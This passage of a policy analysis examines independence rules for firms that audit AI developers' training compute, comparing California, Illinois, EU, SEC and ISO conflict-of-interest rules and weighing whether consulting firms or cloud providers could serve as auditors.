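These rules matter for training compute only if the law covers audits of it. The 2025 drafts covered only audits that a state statute required, and no statute required any. The final definition is much wider. It includes any audit that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and that are necessary to comply with state law. Some audits clearly qualify, such as child-safety audits of chatbots. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes another new law, SB 1119, that now requires chatbot operators to have these audits.

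A compute audit is a borderline case. It arguably counts because a developer can't know whether SB 53 covers a model without adding up the compute, which makes its compute records a system it needs for compliance. But SB 53 uses compute only to decide who is covered. A developer whose run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP can meet all its duties without a precise figure, and one whose run used 10^25 has no such duties.

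Near the threshold, the definition becomes circular. In the earlier example of 30,000 chips running for 120 days, SB 53 applies if utilisation was 35%, so the compute records were necessary for complying with it and the audit was covered. If utilisation was 30%, the law does not apply to the model, and the records were arguably not necessary for compliance. On that reading, an auditor who chose 30% would also have put the audit outside California's independence rules.

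A sensible regulator would reject that result, and the wording allows it to, because the definition depends on what the auditor set out to assess. But an audit firm that didn't want to register could argue for that result in good faith. The agency can issue regulations, and it could settle the matter with one sentence confirming that the definition includes checks on whether a legal threshold applies. That sentence would not help with an audit done only for the European Commission's 10^25 threshold, which is unrelated to state law.

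### SB 813's voluntary verifiers

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Newsom's order requires the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027. The agency can then designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors don't have to apply, and developers don't have to hire one that has applied.

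In writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether the organisation manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. The organisation must not depend on that company for its operations or management, but the text does not list financial dependence alongside these. It may accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the results.

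US rules have long banned financial auditors from charging contingent fees, which depend on the audit's result. Under the same ban, an AI developer could not offer a verifier $1 million for an audit and another $500,000 if the total came out below 10^26 operations. The developer could still hire a different verifier the next year if the total came out above that, which would create much the same incentive without a contract term.

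The ban might also prohibit useful accuracy bonuses like the one in the Gujarat experiment, because they arguably depend on the results of the assessment too. To pay verifiers this way, California would probably have to change the ban's wording.

The agency must also plan how to suspend verifiers, taking into account conflicts of interest, misstatements and poor documentation. Verifiers must report every year on any funding changes that bear on their independence. The agency will hear from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have some influence over the criteria for their own verifiers.

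An audit under a recognised standard can help a company that is sued over harm from an AI system, because the audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. The July 2025 version of the bill would have gone much further by creating a legal presumption in the company's favour if an approved private body had certified its model. That would have made a certificate very valuable and increased the pressure on whoever issued it.

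Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards more required audits.

### An audit requirement in Illinois

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the bill's safety rules. By July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the committee's analysis of SB 813.

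The bill gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs. The audit report must name the staff who worked on it, describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts those staff have. The lead auditor signs the report, state officials may read it, and the developer publishes a summary. These rules require auditors to disclose conflicts but don't prohibit them, so an auditor with shares in the developer could presumably declare them and continue the audit. However, the bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing include independence.

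SB 315 requires audits only of companies that the law covers, so a developer could avoid an audit by underreporting its training compute. Any rule of this kind would have the same gap. Under a law with California's threshold, a developer that reported 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and had no larger model would not be covered, and no auditor would check that figure. To close the gap, the audit requirement would have to start well below the threshold, perhaps at half of it.

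In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create oversight closer to the PCAOB's. A federal centre would license verifiers, write their conflict-of-interest rules, review their results and suspend those that break the rules. Large developers would need to use a licensed verifier twice a year.

### Europe's code and the certification standards

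The EU AI Act does not require an outside audit of a developer's compute figure. The closest provision is in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free of its control. This definition is broader than SB 813's because it includes financial dependence. But because the Code excuses companies that cannot find qualified evaluators, it gives them little reason to help increase the supply. The evaluators also test what a model can do and do not check how much compute went into it.

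The strictest rule on consulting comes from the certification of management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for some purpose. Companies can pay a certification body to confirm that their system meets an international standard. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of all kinds.

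Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body may not sell management-system consultancy to anyone, including companies it will never certify, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley bans cover only a firm's own audit clients. If a related firm has advised a client, the certification body can address the threat to its impartiality by waiting at least two years after the advice ended before certifying that client. For example, if a sister company helped a developer set up its AI procedures until June 2026, the certification body would normally wait until June 2028. The same two-year period applies to individual staff who have advised a client.

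The ISO rule is easy to apply because it bars only one kind of consulting, which certifiers can give up without losing much business. It does not cover other services, such as advice on chips. Certification itself would add little to a compute audit, because a certifier checks that a company has a sound procedure and follows it, but does not recalculate the compute used in the training run.

### Promises from the developers

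In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for regulation, which the committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes. Developers would regularly have to engage a qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review should have no major conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether an ordinary fee counts as a financial interest. Anthropic also suggested public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one company.

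Evaluators could publish most of what they found, but they could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". Training compute is closely related to cost and size, so a compute auditor might be able to check the figure but not publish it. The ban on keeping confidential information would also conflict with AB 1405, which requires auditors to store their evidence for ten years.

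In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this and give evaluators access similar to an employee's.

For compute, this might be the most useful promise any developer has made, because someone who works in the building might notice that a cluster is busy when the records show it idle. But an evaluator who works alongside the training team every day faces a far larger familiarity threat to independence than an accountant who visits each spring. Banking regulators deal with a similar risk because they station examiners inside the largest American banks. Since 2004, federal law has made senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. AB 1405 would impose no waiting period on embedded evaluators.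 A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, or make it less convenient, after an unwelcome report.

On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. According to Mondaq, the companies' executives endorsed a federal vision that favours self-regulation. A board committee that hired the auditor would at least resemble Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley. But "external" only means that the auditor comes from outside the company, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

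The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency that an outside evaluation should have. Members can turn down work that doesn't meet the standard, but the developer can then hire another evaluator.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules for AI auditors with those for financial auditors. The Illinois column is based on the California committee's summary of SB 315.

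| Type of rule | US financial auditors | EU financial auditors | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, for public companies | Yes, for public-interest entities | No | Yes, yearly, for large developers | No |
| Other services | Eight banned | Longer list banned | No list, but no auditing of own work | No list | No management-system consultancy for anyone |
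| Limits on fees | No cap | 70% cap, and scrutiny above 15% of income | None (SB 813 bars fees tied to results) | None | Certifier must show that income does not sway it |
| Rotation of individuals | Five years for lead partners | Seven years | None | None | None |
| Rotation of firms | None | Ten years, extendable | None | None | None |
| Joining the client | One-year wait for senior finance posts | Two-year wait for key partners | No job talks during the audit | None | None |
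| Coming from the client | May not audit the period they worked there | Same | 12 months, if the job involved the audit's subject | Conflicts disclosed | Two years for staff who advised the client |
| Who chooses the auditor | Independent directors | Shareholders, advised by the audit committee | The client | The developer | The client |
| Public inspection | PCAOB | National regulators | Only after a complaint | None, but officials can read reports | Accreditation bodies |

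California's rules address self-review fairly well but barely address self-interest or familiarity. The evidence on financial auditing suggests the opposite priorities, with stronger support for rotating individual auditors and re-checking their work than for banning non-audit services. However, a ban on self-review imposes little burden and needs less proof.

### What California may add

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether developers should have to host verifiers in their labs. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and the governor released it two days later (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a law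 professor who studies AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

The report's proposals would replace much of the voluntary system. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. Verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, which would fix the weakness in AB 1405's reporting rule.

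CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so this pressure comes only from its need for access. Assigning auditors would ease the pressure only if developers also had to give them access.

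Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. Developers could reduce the surcharge by buying cheaper, less thorough audits, an incentive that a levy on total computing spending would not create.

The recommendation with the largest consequences for compute auditors would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would allow the state to limit it. That figure would be even harder to check than training compute. Suppose the limit were 10% of a developer's 100,000 chips. AI agents run experiments on 12,000 chips, but on 4,000 of those an engineer approves each experiment before it starts. The developer is over the limit if approved experiments count as automated, but within it, at 8,000 chips, if they don't.

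A cap on automated research would also change which companies would benefit from a lenient auditor. Under SB 53, only developers with models near the threshold have that incentive. The cap would constrain the largest companies most, and would apply every day rather than once per model. Those companies' compute records would clearly be systems they need to comply with state law, so checking the records would be a covered AI audit.

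The recommendations are not binding. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to carry them out, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

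## Which rules would restrain an auditor that also sells safety consulting?

Suppose an AI developer pays a firm $1 million a year to audit its training compute, about the price of a second-level audit. Every year it also buys four other services from the same firm:

- The firm designs and maintains a system that logs which chips ran which jobs ($400,000).
- It drafts and revises the developer's safety policy, the document that sets out how the developer will handle dangerous models ($200,000).
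- Its engineers do attack testing, which means trying to trick the models into giving dangerous help ($1.5 million).
- It trains the developer's staff in safety procedures ($100,000).

The developer is worth $3.2 million a year to the firm, and less than a third of that comes from the audit.

Neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the EU regulation applies to compute audits, because both concern audits of accounts. Lawmakers could extend the same rules to compute audits by replacing references to financial information with "compute records". If AB 1405 covers compute audits, its rules would apply without this change.

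### The logging system

The SEC's independence rule (2021) bars an auditor from designing a system that gathers the data behind a client's accounts, and from running the client's information system or supervising the people who run it. The rule's exception for work that the auditor will not have to test would not apply to a compute auditor, because testing the records in such systems is most of the job.

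The EU also bans its auditors from designing financial IT systems, and it treats this service more severely than most. If an auditor's sister firm sells a banned service to a client's subsidiary outside the EU, the regulation on EUR-Lex sometimes lets the auditor keep the audit by taking precautions. No precaution is enough if the service was bookkeeping, making management decisions, or designing financial controls or financial IT systems.

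AB 1405's ban on self-review reaches the same result without any analogy.

The SEC's rule might apply literally if the firm also audited the developer's accounts. The developer could use the chip logs to divide its computing bill between research and serving customers. That division affects the accounts, so the logging system would supply data for both audits.

### The safety policy and the training

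Drafting the developer's safety policy is harder to classify. The SEC forbids auditors to make decisions for a client, but here the firm only writes a draft, and the developer's managers decide whether to adopt it. The EU bans services that involve "playing any part" in a client's decision-making, which could cover a draft that managers always accept unchanged. The SEC also bans any service that only a licensed lawyer could provide. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy, so drafting one to satisfy that law may come close to legal advice.

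A compute auditor does not normally have to judge a safety policy, so a ban on self-review usually would not stop the audit firm from drafting one. But the policy might require extra tests once a model passes a certain amount of training compute. If the firm's draft also explained how to count that compute, the firm would be auditing with its own counting rule, and AB 1405 should prevent that.

The answer also depends on the scope of the audit. A firm that did the yearly safety audit in Illinois's SB 315 would probably have to judge the policy it drafted. It might also have to judge its own attack tests, since AB 1405's self-review ban includes any "assessment" the auditor carried out. A developer that wanted to keep buying the firm's consulting could hire it for only the compute audit and give the safety audit to another firm.

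None of the lists bans staff training as such. But the SEC's rule on human resources covers "formal testing or evaluation programs", so a course that ends with a graded exam could be a problem. A course that taught engineers how to label training jobs would be a more serious problem, because the auditor would later check those labels.

### Attack testing

The largest contract has nothing to do with counting compute. Attack tests show how a model behaves, and the firm can work out the chips' utilisation without looking at them. The firm therefore never has to review its own work, and neither the American nor the European list includes anything like this service. (The SEC does ban "ongoing monitoring" for a client, which might cover a firm that watched the models every day.)

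The consulting contract still gives the firm a reason to be lenient. In the earlier example of 30,000 chips, an auditor that insists on 35% utilisation instead of 30% risks losing the $1.5 million contract along with the audit.

The EU's 70% fee cap would reduce this pressure by limiting permitted services to $700,000 a year. The policy, attack testing and training together cost $1.8 million, so the firm would have to give up $1.1 million of that work. If it kept the policy and training, it could do $400,000 of testing. Besides the gaps described earlier, EU countries may let their regulators exempt a firm from the cap for up to two years, and a compute auditor could plausibly ask for an exemption because so few firms have its skills.

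AB 1405's general standard could apply to the whole testing contract. In the version published by CalMatters, the exception for reasonable pay covers only the audit, so California could treat a testing contract worth more than the audit as a financial interest that impairs the firm's independence. It could also decide that $1.5 million does not impair independence, because the standard sets no dollar limit. Unless the state issues regulations, the firm's lawyers will make that judgment first.

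Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and other work such as consulting, but don't specify whether a firm could do both for one client with separate teams. Attack testing is arguably assurance, since they list security testing firms among the possible auditors, so the boundary might not affect it. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test models.)

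They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for a material share of their income, and this does affect attack testing. If the firm earns $20 million a year, the developer supplies 16% of it, which is above the usual benchmarks of 10% and 15%. Without the testing, the developer would supply 9.2% of the firm's income. But Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher benchmark because there are so few frontier developers. With a 20% benchmark, the firm could keep all its contracts.

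The answers in the table for the US and EU all assume that lawmakers extend the existing rules there to audits of compute. An asterisk marks an answer that also depends on reading a rule's wording about financial information or a statutory audit as if it were about compute.

| Service | US list | EU list | EU 70% cap | AB 1405, self-review | AB 1405, general standard | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
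| Logging system, $400,000 | Banned* | Banned* | Not counted, because banned | Banned | Probably banned | Restricted as consulting |
| Safety policy, $200,000 | Allowed if managers decide | Doubtful | Counts towards the cap* | Allowed, unless it sets counting rules | Probably allowed | Restricted as consulting |
| Attack testing, $1.5 million | Allowed | Allowed | Cut to $400,000* | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed, but adds to fee dependence |
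| Staff training, $100,000 | Probably allowed | Allowed | Counts towards the cap* | Allowed, unless it covers job labels | Probably allowed | Restricted as consulting |

### How much the firm still has to lose

The earlier calculation about re-checks can be adapted to this firm. Suppose again that the developer leaves if the auditor is strict, and that the regulator withdraws the licence of an auditor it catches being lenient. The firm earns $8 million of its $20 million from audits. Without a licence it would lose all of that but could go on consulting. If the developer is worth *L* million dollars to the firm and the regulator catches a false figure with probability *p*, honesty pays better when

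p × 8 > L

| Rule | Firm's income from the developer | Chance of being caught that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 million | Over 40% |
| Ban on self-review only | $2.8 million | Over 35% |
| EU list and 70% cap | $1.7 million | Over 21% |
| Ban on all other services to an audit client | $1.0 million | Over 12.5% |

A ban on self-review removes only an eighth of the firm's income from the developer, so it hardly changes the incentive to be lenient. It is still worth having because it addresses errors that even an honest auditor would miss in its own work. Addressing the financial incentive requires a cap, a full ban or a strictly enforced general standard.

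The calculation probably exaggerates the difference between these rules. A firm caught falsifying compute audits would lose consulting clients too, as happened to the rest of Arthur Andersen's business. The studies of financial auditors also found a much weaker link between consulting income and lenient audits than simple arithmetic about incentives would predict. But those studies mostly covered firms with hundreds of clients, and a compute auditor may have only a handful.

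### Firms that already sell both

The large accounting firms come closest to the hypothetical auditor that also sells safety consulting. In August, Deloitte (2026) expanded a set of AI services "combining advisory and assurance services". It helps companies set up governance frameworks, assess AI risks, validate models and redesign their controls, and it also offers assurance reports. In April, EY (2026) announced services covering AI governance, risk management and controls "for audit and non-audit clients". KPMG sells both model validation and formal assurance, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*.

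None of this in itself breaks the independence rules, since a financial auditor may sell formal assurance to its clients, and the firms can refuse to sell a particular client a conflicting service. PwC UK (2025) describes its new independent assurance as distinct from its existing AI advisory and testing work. The distinction is sensible, but it would not by itself prevent one client from buying both.

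AB 1405 would restrain accounting firms less directly than specialist firms, because accountants can follow their profession's code instead of the law's independence standards. When an accountant reports on something other than financial accounts, the code generally permits other services unrelated to the subject of the report. The code would therefore probably stop an accounting firm from auditing a logging system it had built, but would not stop it from selling attack tests to the same developer.

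The Center for Audit Quality argues that public company auditors are especially well suited to AI assurance because of their independence, professional standards and experience in evaluating controls, according to Corporate Board Member's *Building Trust In AI*. The Center advocates for the profession and so has an interest in saying this, but the argument has some merit. The SEC expects a firm with more than 500 public audit clients to track its partners' investments with an automated system, provide yearly independence training and conduct internal inspections. A compute audit firm with 20 employees is unlikely to do any of this. However, the accounting firms built their systems to find conflicts with companies whose accounts they audit, and would have to extend them to cover compute clients.

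Accounting firms also have alliances with technology companies. EY's audit software, which supports 160,000 audits, runs on Microsoft's cloud and AI under what EY calls a strategic alliance. Microsoft also trains its own AI models. Francine McKenna, a journalist who used to work at KPMG and PwC, argues in her newsletter article *Auditor Independence* that all the big firms are automating their audits with software from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft while signing agreements to market those companies' tools to other clients. She is a fierce critic of the firms, and she gives no figures in the article for the agreements' value.

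The SEC bans direct business relationships between an auditor and its audit client, apart from selling professional services or being an ordinary customer. It once barred EY from taking on new audit clients for six months because EY had done business with PeopleSoft, a software company whose accounts it audited. EY's alliance with Microsoft is allowed because Deloitte audits Microsoft's accounts. The ban would still not apply if EY audited Microsoft's training compute. The accounting profession's code also restricts joint business with clients, but the restriction depends on whether the arrangement is material.

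A fee cap would miss most alliance income. When an accounting firm earns money by installing a developer's software for a bank, the bank pays, so the income isn't a fee from the developer. Yet the developer can end the alliance if it dislikes an audit. A rule for compute auditors would also need to ban alliances with audited developers, or include a general independence standard that someone enforces.

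Specialist evaluators have fewer services to sell but depend more on each sale. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They put Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20 staff. Others, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, test whether a model's safeguards withstand attacks. Specialist evaluators as a group depend partly on payments from developers. At the salary of $400,000 assumed earlier, a $1.5 million testing contract would cover nearly four engineers, almost a fifth of a 20-person firm.

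### Audit-only firms or a ban for the same client?

The simplest full ban would bar compute auditors from selling other services to any developer. One objection is that this would drive out the few firms with the skills to do the audits. Suppose there are four qualified firms, and seven developers each spend $1 million on a compute audit and $2.2 million on other services. The audits would be worth $7 million in total and the other work $15.4 million.

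If two firms chose audits, they would earn $3.5 million each while the two consulting firms earned $7.7 million each. One of the auditors would do better by switching to consulting, because three consulting firms would earn about $5.1 million each. The remaining auditor would then earn $7 million and have no reason to leave. All seven developers would depend on one audit firm, with no other auditor to replace it or check its work.

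A regulator could change this result by paying more for audits, and new firms might enter the market. ISO's ban on consultancy by certification bodies shows that an audit-only rule can work, but certifiers have far more than seven potential clients, so the objection is strong for now.

A ban that only stops a firm from auditing and advising the same client avoids most of this problem. All four firms could audit some developers and sell services to others. A developer that bought its safety work from one firm could still choose its auditor from the other three. The American bans already work this way, as the SEC's *Final Rule* of 2000 made explicit.

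With only seven developers, though, a same-client ban would protect independence less than it does in financial auditing. An accounting firm that is strict with one company can still sell consulting to thousands of others, few of which will hear about it. A compute auditor could sell consulting only to the six other developers, which may well hear that it was strict and hire a more lenient firm for their safety work.

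A developer could also offer its current auditor consulting work for the following year. The SEC's service bans end with the audit relationship, so a firm could give up the audit in March and start a large consulting contract in April. A rule for compute auditors could bar the firm from selling other services to the developer for two years after its last audit.

The ban would also have to cover subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues expect large professional firms to team up with specialists, because few organisations have all the necessary skills. If an accounting firm led the compute audit and a specialist read the logs, a ban on the accounting firm alone would let the specialist sell attack tests to the same developer. The EU's ban extends to other members of the auditor's network, but a subcontractor does not have to belong to that network.

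Lawmakers could also bar auditors above some threshold from consulting for developers. A threshold based on the number of audits would be easy to avoid. If the ban began at three audited developers, four firms could share the seven developers without any firm auditing more than two. A threshold based on the firm's total income would make more sense. A large accounting firm would hardly notice losing the fees from advising seven developers, while a specialist with 20 staff might go bankrupt. But the large firms might value their alliances more than the audits and leave compute auditing to the specialists.

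It therefore seems better to start with a same-client ban for everyone and add the income threshold once there are enough specialists to replace any large firm that leaves. If a developer could not find an auditor without a conflict of interest, the regulator could grant a temporary exemption, which Brundage and colleagues would want justified and prominently disclosed. An exemption for attack testing could be tolerable if the regulator re-checked the audit. No exemption should let a firm audit a logging system it built, because disclosure would not help the firm see its own mistakes.

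## Could a cloud company audit the computing power it rents out?

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer already holds billing and monitoring records that a consulting firm or a specialist evaluator would have to ask for. Its engineers understand large clusters. The developer also keeps its code and data on the company's machines, so it might prefer this auditor to an unfamiliar one.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for using cloud companies to check AI developers. Governments already make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The paper proposed that cloud companies do similar work by keeping records on large customers, checking what those customers told the government and, where necessary, cutting them off. Its main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers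 to report training runs above 10^26 operations but did not say how anyone would verify the reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

The paper calls this a possible "independent form of validation". The data do come from somebody other than the developer, but that doesn't make the cloud company independent in the accountants' sense, and the paper raises concerns about cloud companies with close ties to developers.

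### What the records can show

| Data | What they show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: chip types, numbers and hours | The most that the customer could have computed | The chips may have stood idle |
| Cluster data: power use, traffic between servers | Whether the chips were working together on one job | Power use does not rise in step with calculations |
| Chip data: utilisation, memory traffic | A close estimate of the operations performed | Only some cloud companies collect them |
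| The customer's code and training data | What the job was for | Cloud companies normally do not look |

In the earlier example, a developer rents 30,000 chips for 120 days. The cloud company can work out from its bills that the chips could have performed 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, but it has to assume a utilisation rate to estimate how many they actually performed. At 34%, the rate Heim and colleagues use in one example, the run would total 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold. If the developer claimed 30%, the run would be under it. Only data from the chips can settle whether the run crossed the threshold.

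Chip data cover everything the chips did, including failed experiments and jobs for other models. To separate the jobs, a cloud company could try to recognise training by its pattern. In 2024, that pattern was tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate and exchanging little data with the internet. Researchers trained classifiers on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs and reported 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model.

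Heim and colleagues warn that an error rate of 5% may still be too high. Suppose a cloud company runs 200 very large jobs a year, and ten of them are training runs that a law covers. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would raise nine or ten false alarms among the other 190, about as many as there are real cases. The researchers also ran most of the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than in a real data centre. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from them. On the chips, generating those answers looks much like serving customers.

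Later work has not removed these limits. However, Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between periodic audits, and a cloud company's data would suit that well because its machines already collect it continuously.

### What the company has at stake

The most obvious conflict of interest is the rent a cloud company collects from the customer it would audit. A $1 billion cloud contract is worth more than 1,600 times the $600,000 that a basic audit might cost. Some contracts are far larger, such as Anthropic's commitment to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

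Cloud companies can also own large stakes in their customers. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to the filing described in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Together, the stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

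Amazon could gain more from Anthropic than its current shares would bring, because it also holds notes, which are loans that it can exchange for Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year it lent the money (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). Exchanging them all would raise its stake to 23.8%. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it owned about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. New investors have probably reduced Microsoft's stake since then.

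| What the cloud company could gain or lose | Amount | Multiple of a $600,000 audit fee |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the 30,000-chip run | $86 million | 140 |
| A large cloud contract | $1 billion | 1,700 |
| A $1 change in Anthropic's share price, for Amazon | $1.9 billion | 3,200 |
| An average year of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon | $10 billion | 17,000 |
| Amazon's Anthropic shares at the offer price | About $158 billion | 260,000 |

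Only one of the EU's two fee rules could restrict this conflict. If renting out chips counted as a non-audit service, the 70% cap would allow $420,000 of it alongside a $600,000 audit. Allowing $10 billion a year would require an audit fee of more than $14 billion. The 15% rule on fee dependence would not apply, because $10 billion is less than 2% of Amazon's yearly revenue. Amazon could perhaps afford to lose a client of that size, but the loss would certainly matter to the managers of its cloud business.

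It is less clear that the cloud company would want a low compute figure. The largest models are presumably so far above SB 53's 10^26 threshold that a friendly auditor could not bring them under it, and the law costs the cloud company nothing. The conflict of interest would matter much more if California limited the computing power that developers may use for automated AI research, as its advisers proposed in November. Developers might then rent fewer chips, so an accurate figure could cost both the developer and the cloud company money.

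Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, which could bias them against customers who compete with them. A cloud company might want a smaller competitor to cross a legal threshold. As auditor, it would also see job labels and training logs that it can't normally read, and could learn how a rival divides its computing between the main training run and reinforcement learning. Google also trains its own models on its own chips, so it would sometimes be auditing itself.

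An audit could also require a cloud company to reveal its own mistakes. If a law made cloud companies report large training runs, as Heim and colleagues proposed, a company that missed a developer's undeclared run could not expose it in an audit without admitting its own failure. Low utilisation can also embarrass a cloud company, because it sometimes means that chips or network links broke down. If the contract promised compensation for breakdowns, the company would have a reason to overstate utilisation.

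### Which rules would bar it outright

The rules for financial auditors would settle most cases quickly if lawmakers extended them to compute audits. The SEC's rule on financial interests bars an audit firm from having any direct investment in a client, such as stocks, bonds, notes or options, however small. Amazon and Google therefore could not audit Anthropic, even though their shares generally carry no votes and a company belonging to the founders was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports. Even if Amazon held no shares, its Anthropic notes would disqualify it, as would the rule's ban on lending to a client.

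The SEC loosened these rules for individuals in 2000, so a partner with no influence over an audit may own shares in the client. It did not loosen them for the firm's own investments.

A cloud company that owns no part of the developer would still break the rule on business relationships. Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in an interview summarised by NYSSCPA that "you can’t have direct business relationships with audit clients." The rule has exceptions for professional services and ordinary purchases, but neither fits well, because renting out chips does not look much like a professional service and the cloud company is selling rather than buying. Many cloud companies also resell the developer's models to their own customers, which is even harder to fit into an exception.

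The SEC's ban on auditors running a client's information system probably applies too, since a cloud company does something similar when it keeps a training cluster running.

AB 1405's ban on self-review would lead to the same result, though this is less certain. In the text published by CalMatters, the ban covers systems that the auditor "operated for the auditee". A cloud company operates the cluster, but it could argue that the developer operated the training run and that the billing and monitoring systems serve the cloud company itself. This argument seems weak when the audit depends on those systems. Even if the argument succeeded, the law's general standard would still apply, and it is hard to see how a company that holds $158 billion of a client's shares could meet it.

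| Rule | Cloud company that owns part of the developer | Cloud company that only rents it chips |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, financial interests | Bars it, whatever the size of the stake | Does not apply |
| SEC, business relationships | Bars it | Almost certainly bars it |
| SEC, running the client's systems | Probably bars it | Probably bars it |
| AB 1405, self-review | Probably bars it | Probably bars it |
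| AB 1405, general standard | Almost certainly bars it | Probably bars it if the contract is large |
| EU, 70% cap | Limits the rent, but only after three years | Same |
| EU, 15% of income | Rarely applies to the largest companies | May apply to a small one |

Auditing through a separate subsidiary would not help a cloud company under the SEC's rules, which treat a firm's parents and subsidiaries as part of the firm. AB 1405 does not define an auditor this way, so a subsidiary could claim that it never operated anything. Disqualifying it would then depend on the general standard.

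A cloud company could instead audit developers that rent from its competitors. It would have the skills and no rental income from them to lose, although it might hope to win them as customers. If the SEC's investment rule applied to these audits, it would bar all three of the largest cloud companies from auditing Anthropic, because each has a stake in it. Microsoft's stake comes from an agreement to buy shares alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Technopolis News.

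### Confirming instead of auditing

Financial auditors already use evidence from companies that could not do the audit themselves. To check a client's cash, an auditor asks the bank for the balance on a certain date, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The PCAOB's current standard, which applies to accounts for years ending on or after 15 June 2025, expects auditors to confirm cash this way or to look at the bank's own records. The bank may be the client's biggest lender, but it is only answering a narrow factual question. It also has good reason not to overstate the balance, because it would then owe the extra money.

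A cloud company could confirm computing power in much the same way:

1. The developer gives the auditor its complete compute records for the run.
2. The auditor asks the cloud company for all the chips and hours it billed to the developer and to any company under the developer's control. It also asks for chip data on twelve days, drawn at random.
3. The cloud company replies to the auditor without going through the developer.
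4. The auditor compares the two sets of records and investigates any differences.

Suppose the developer's records show 27,500 chips at 35% utilisation, or 9.98 × 10^25 FLOP, but the cloud company billed it for 30,000 chips. The missing 2,500 may have been spares, or may have run experiments that the developer is allowed to leave out. The developer now has to explain what those chips were doing, and the auditor still has to judge the explanation.

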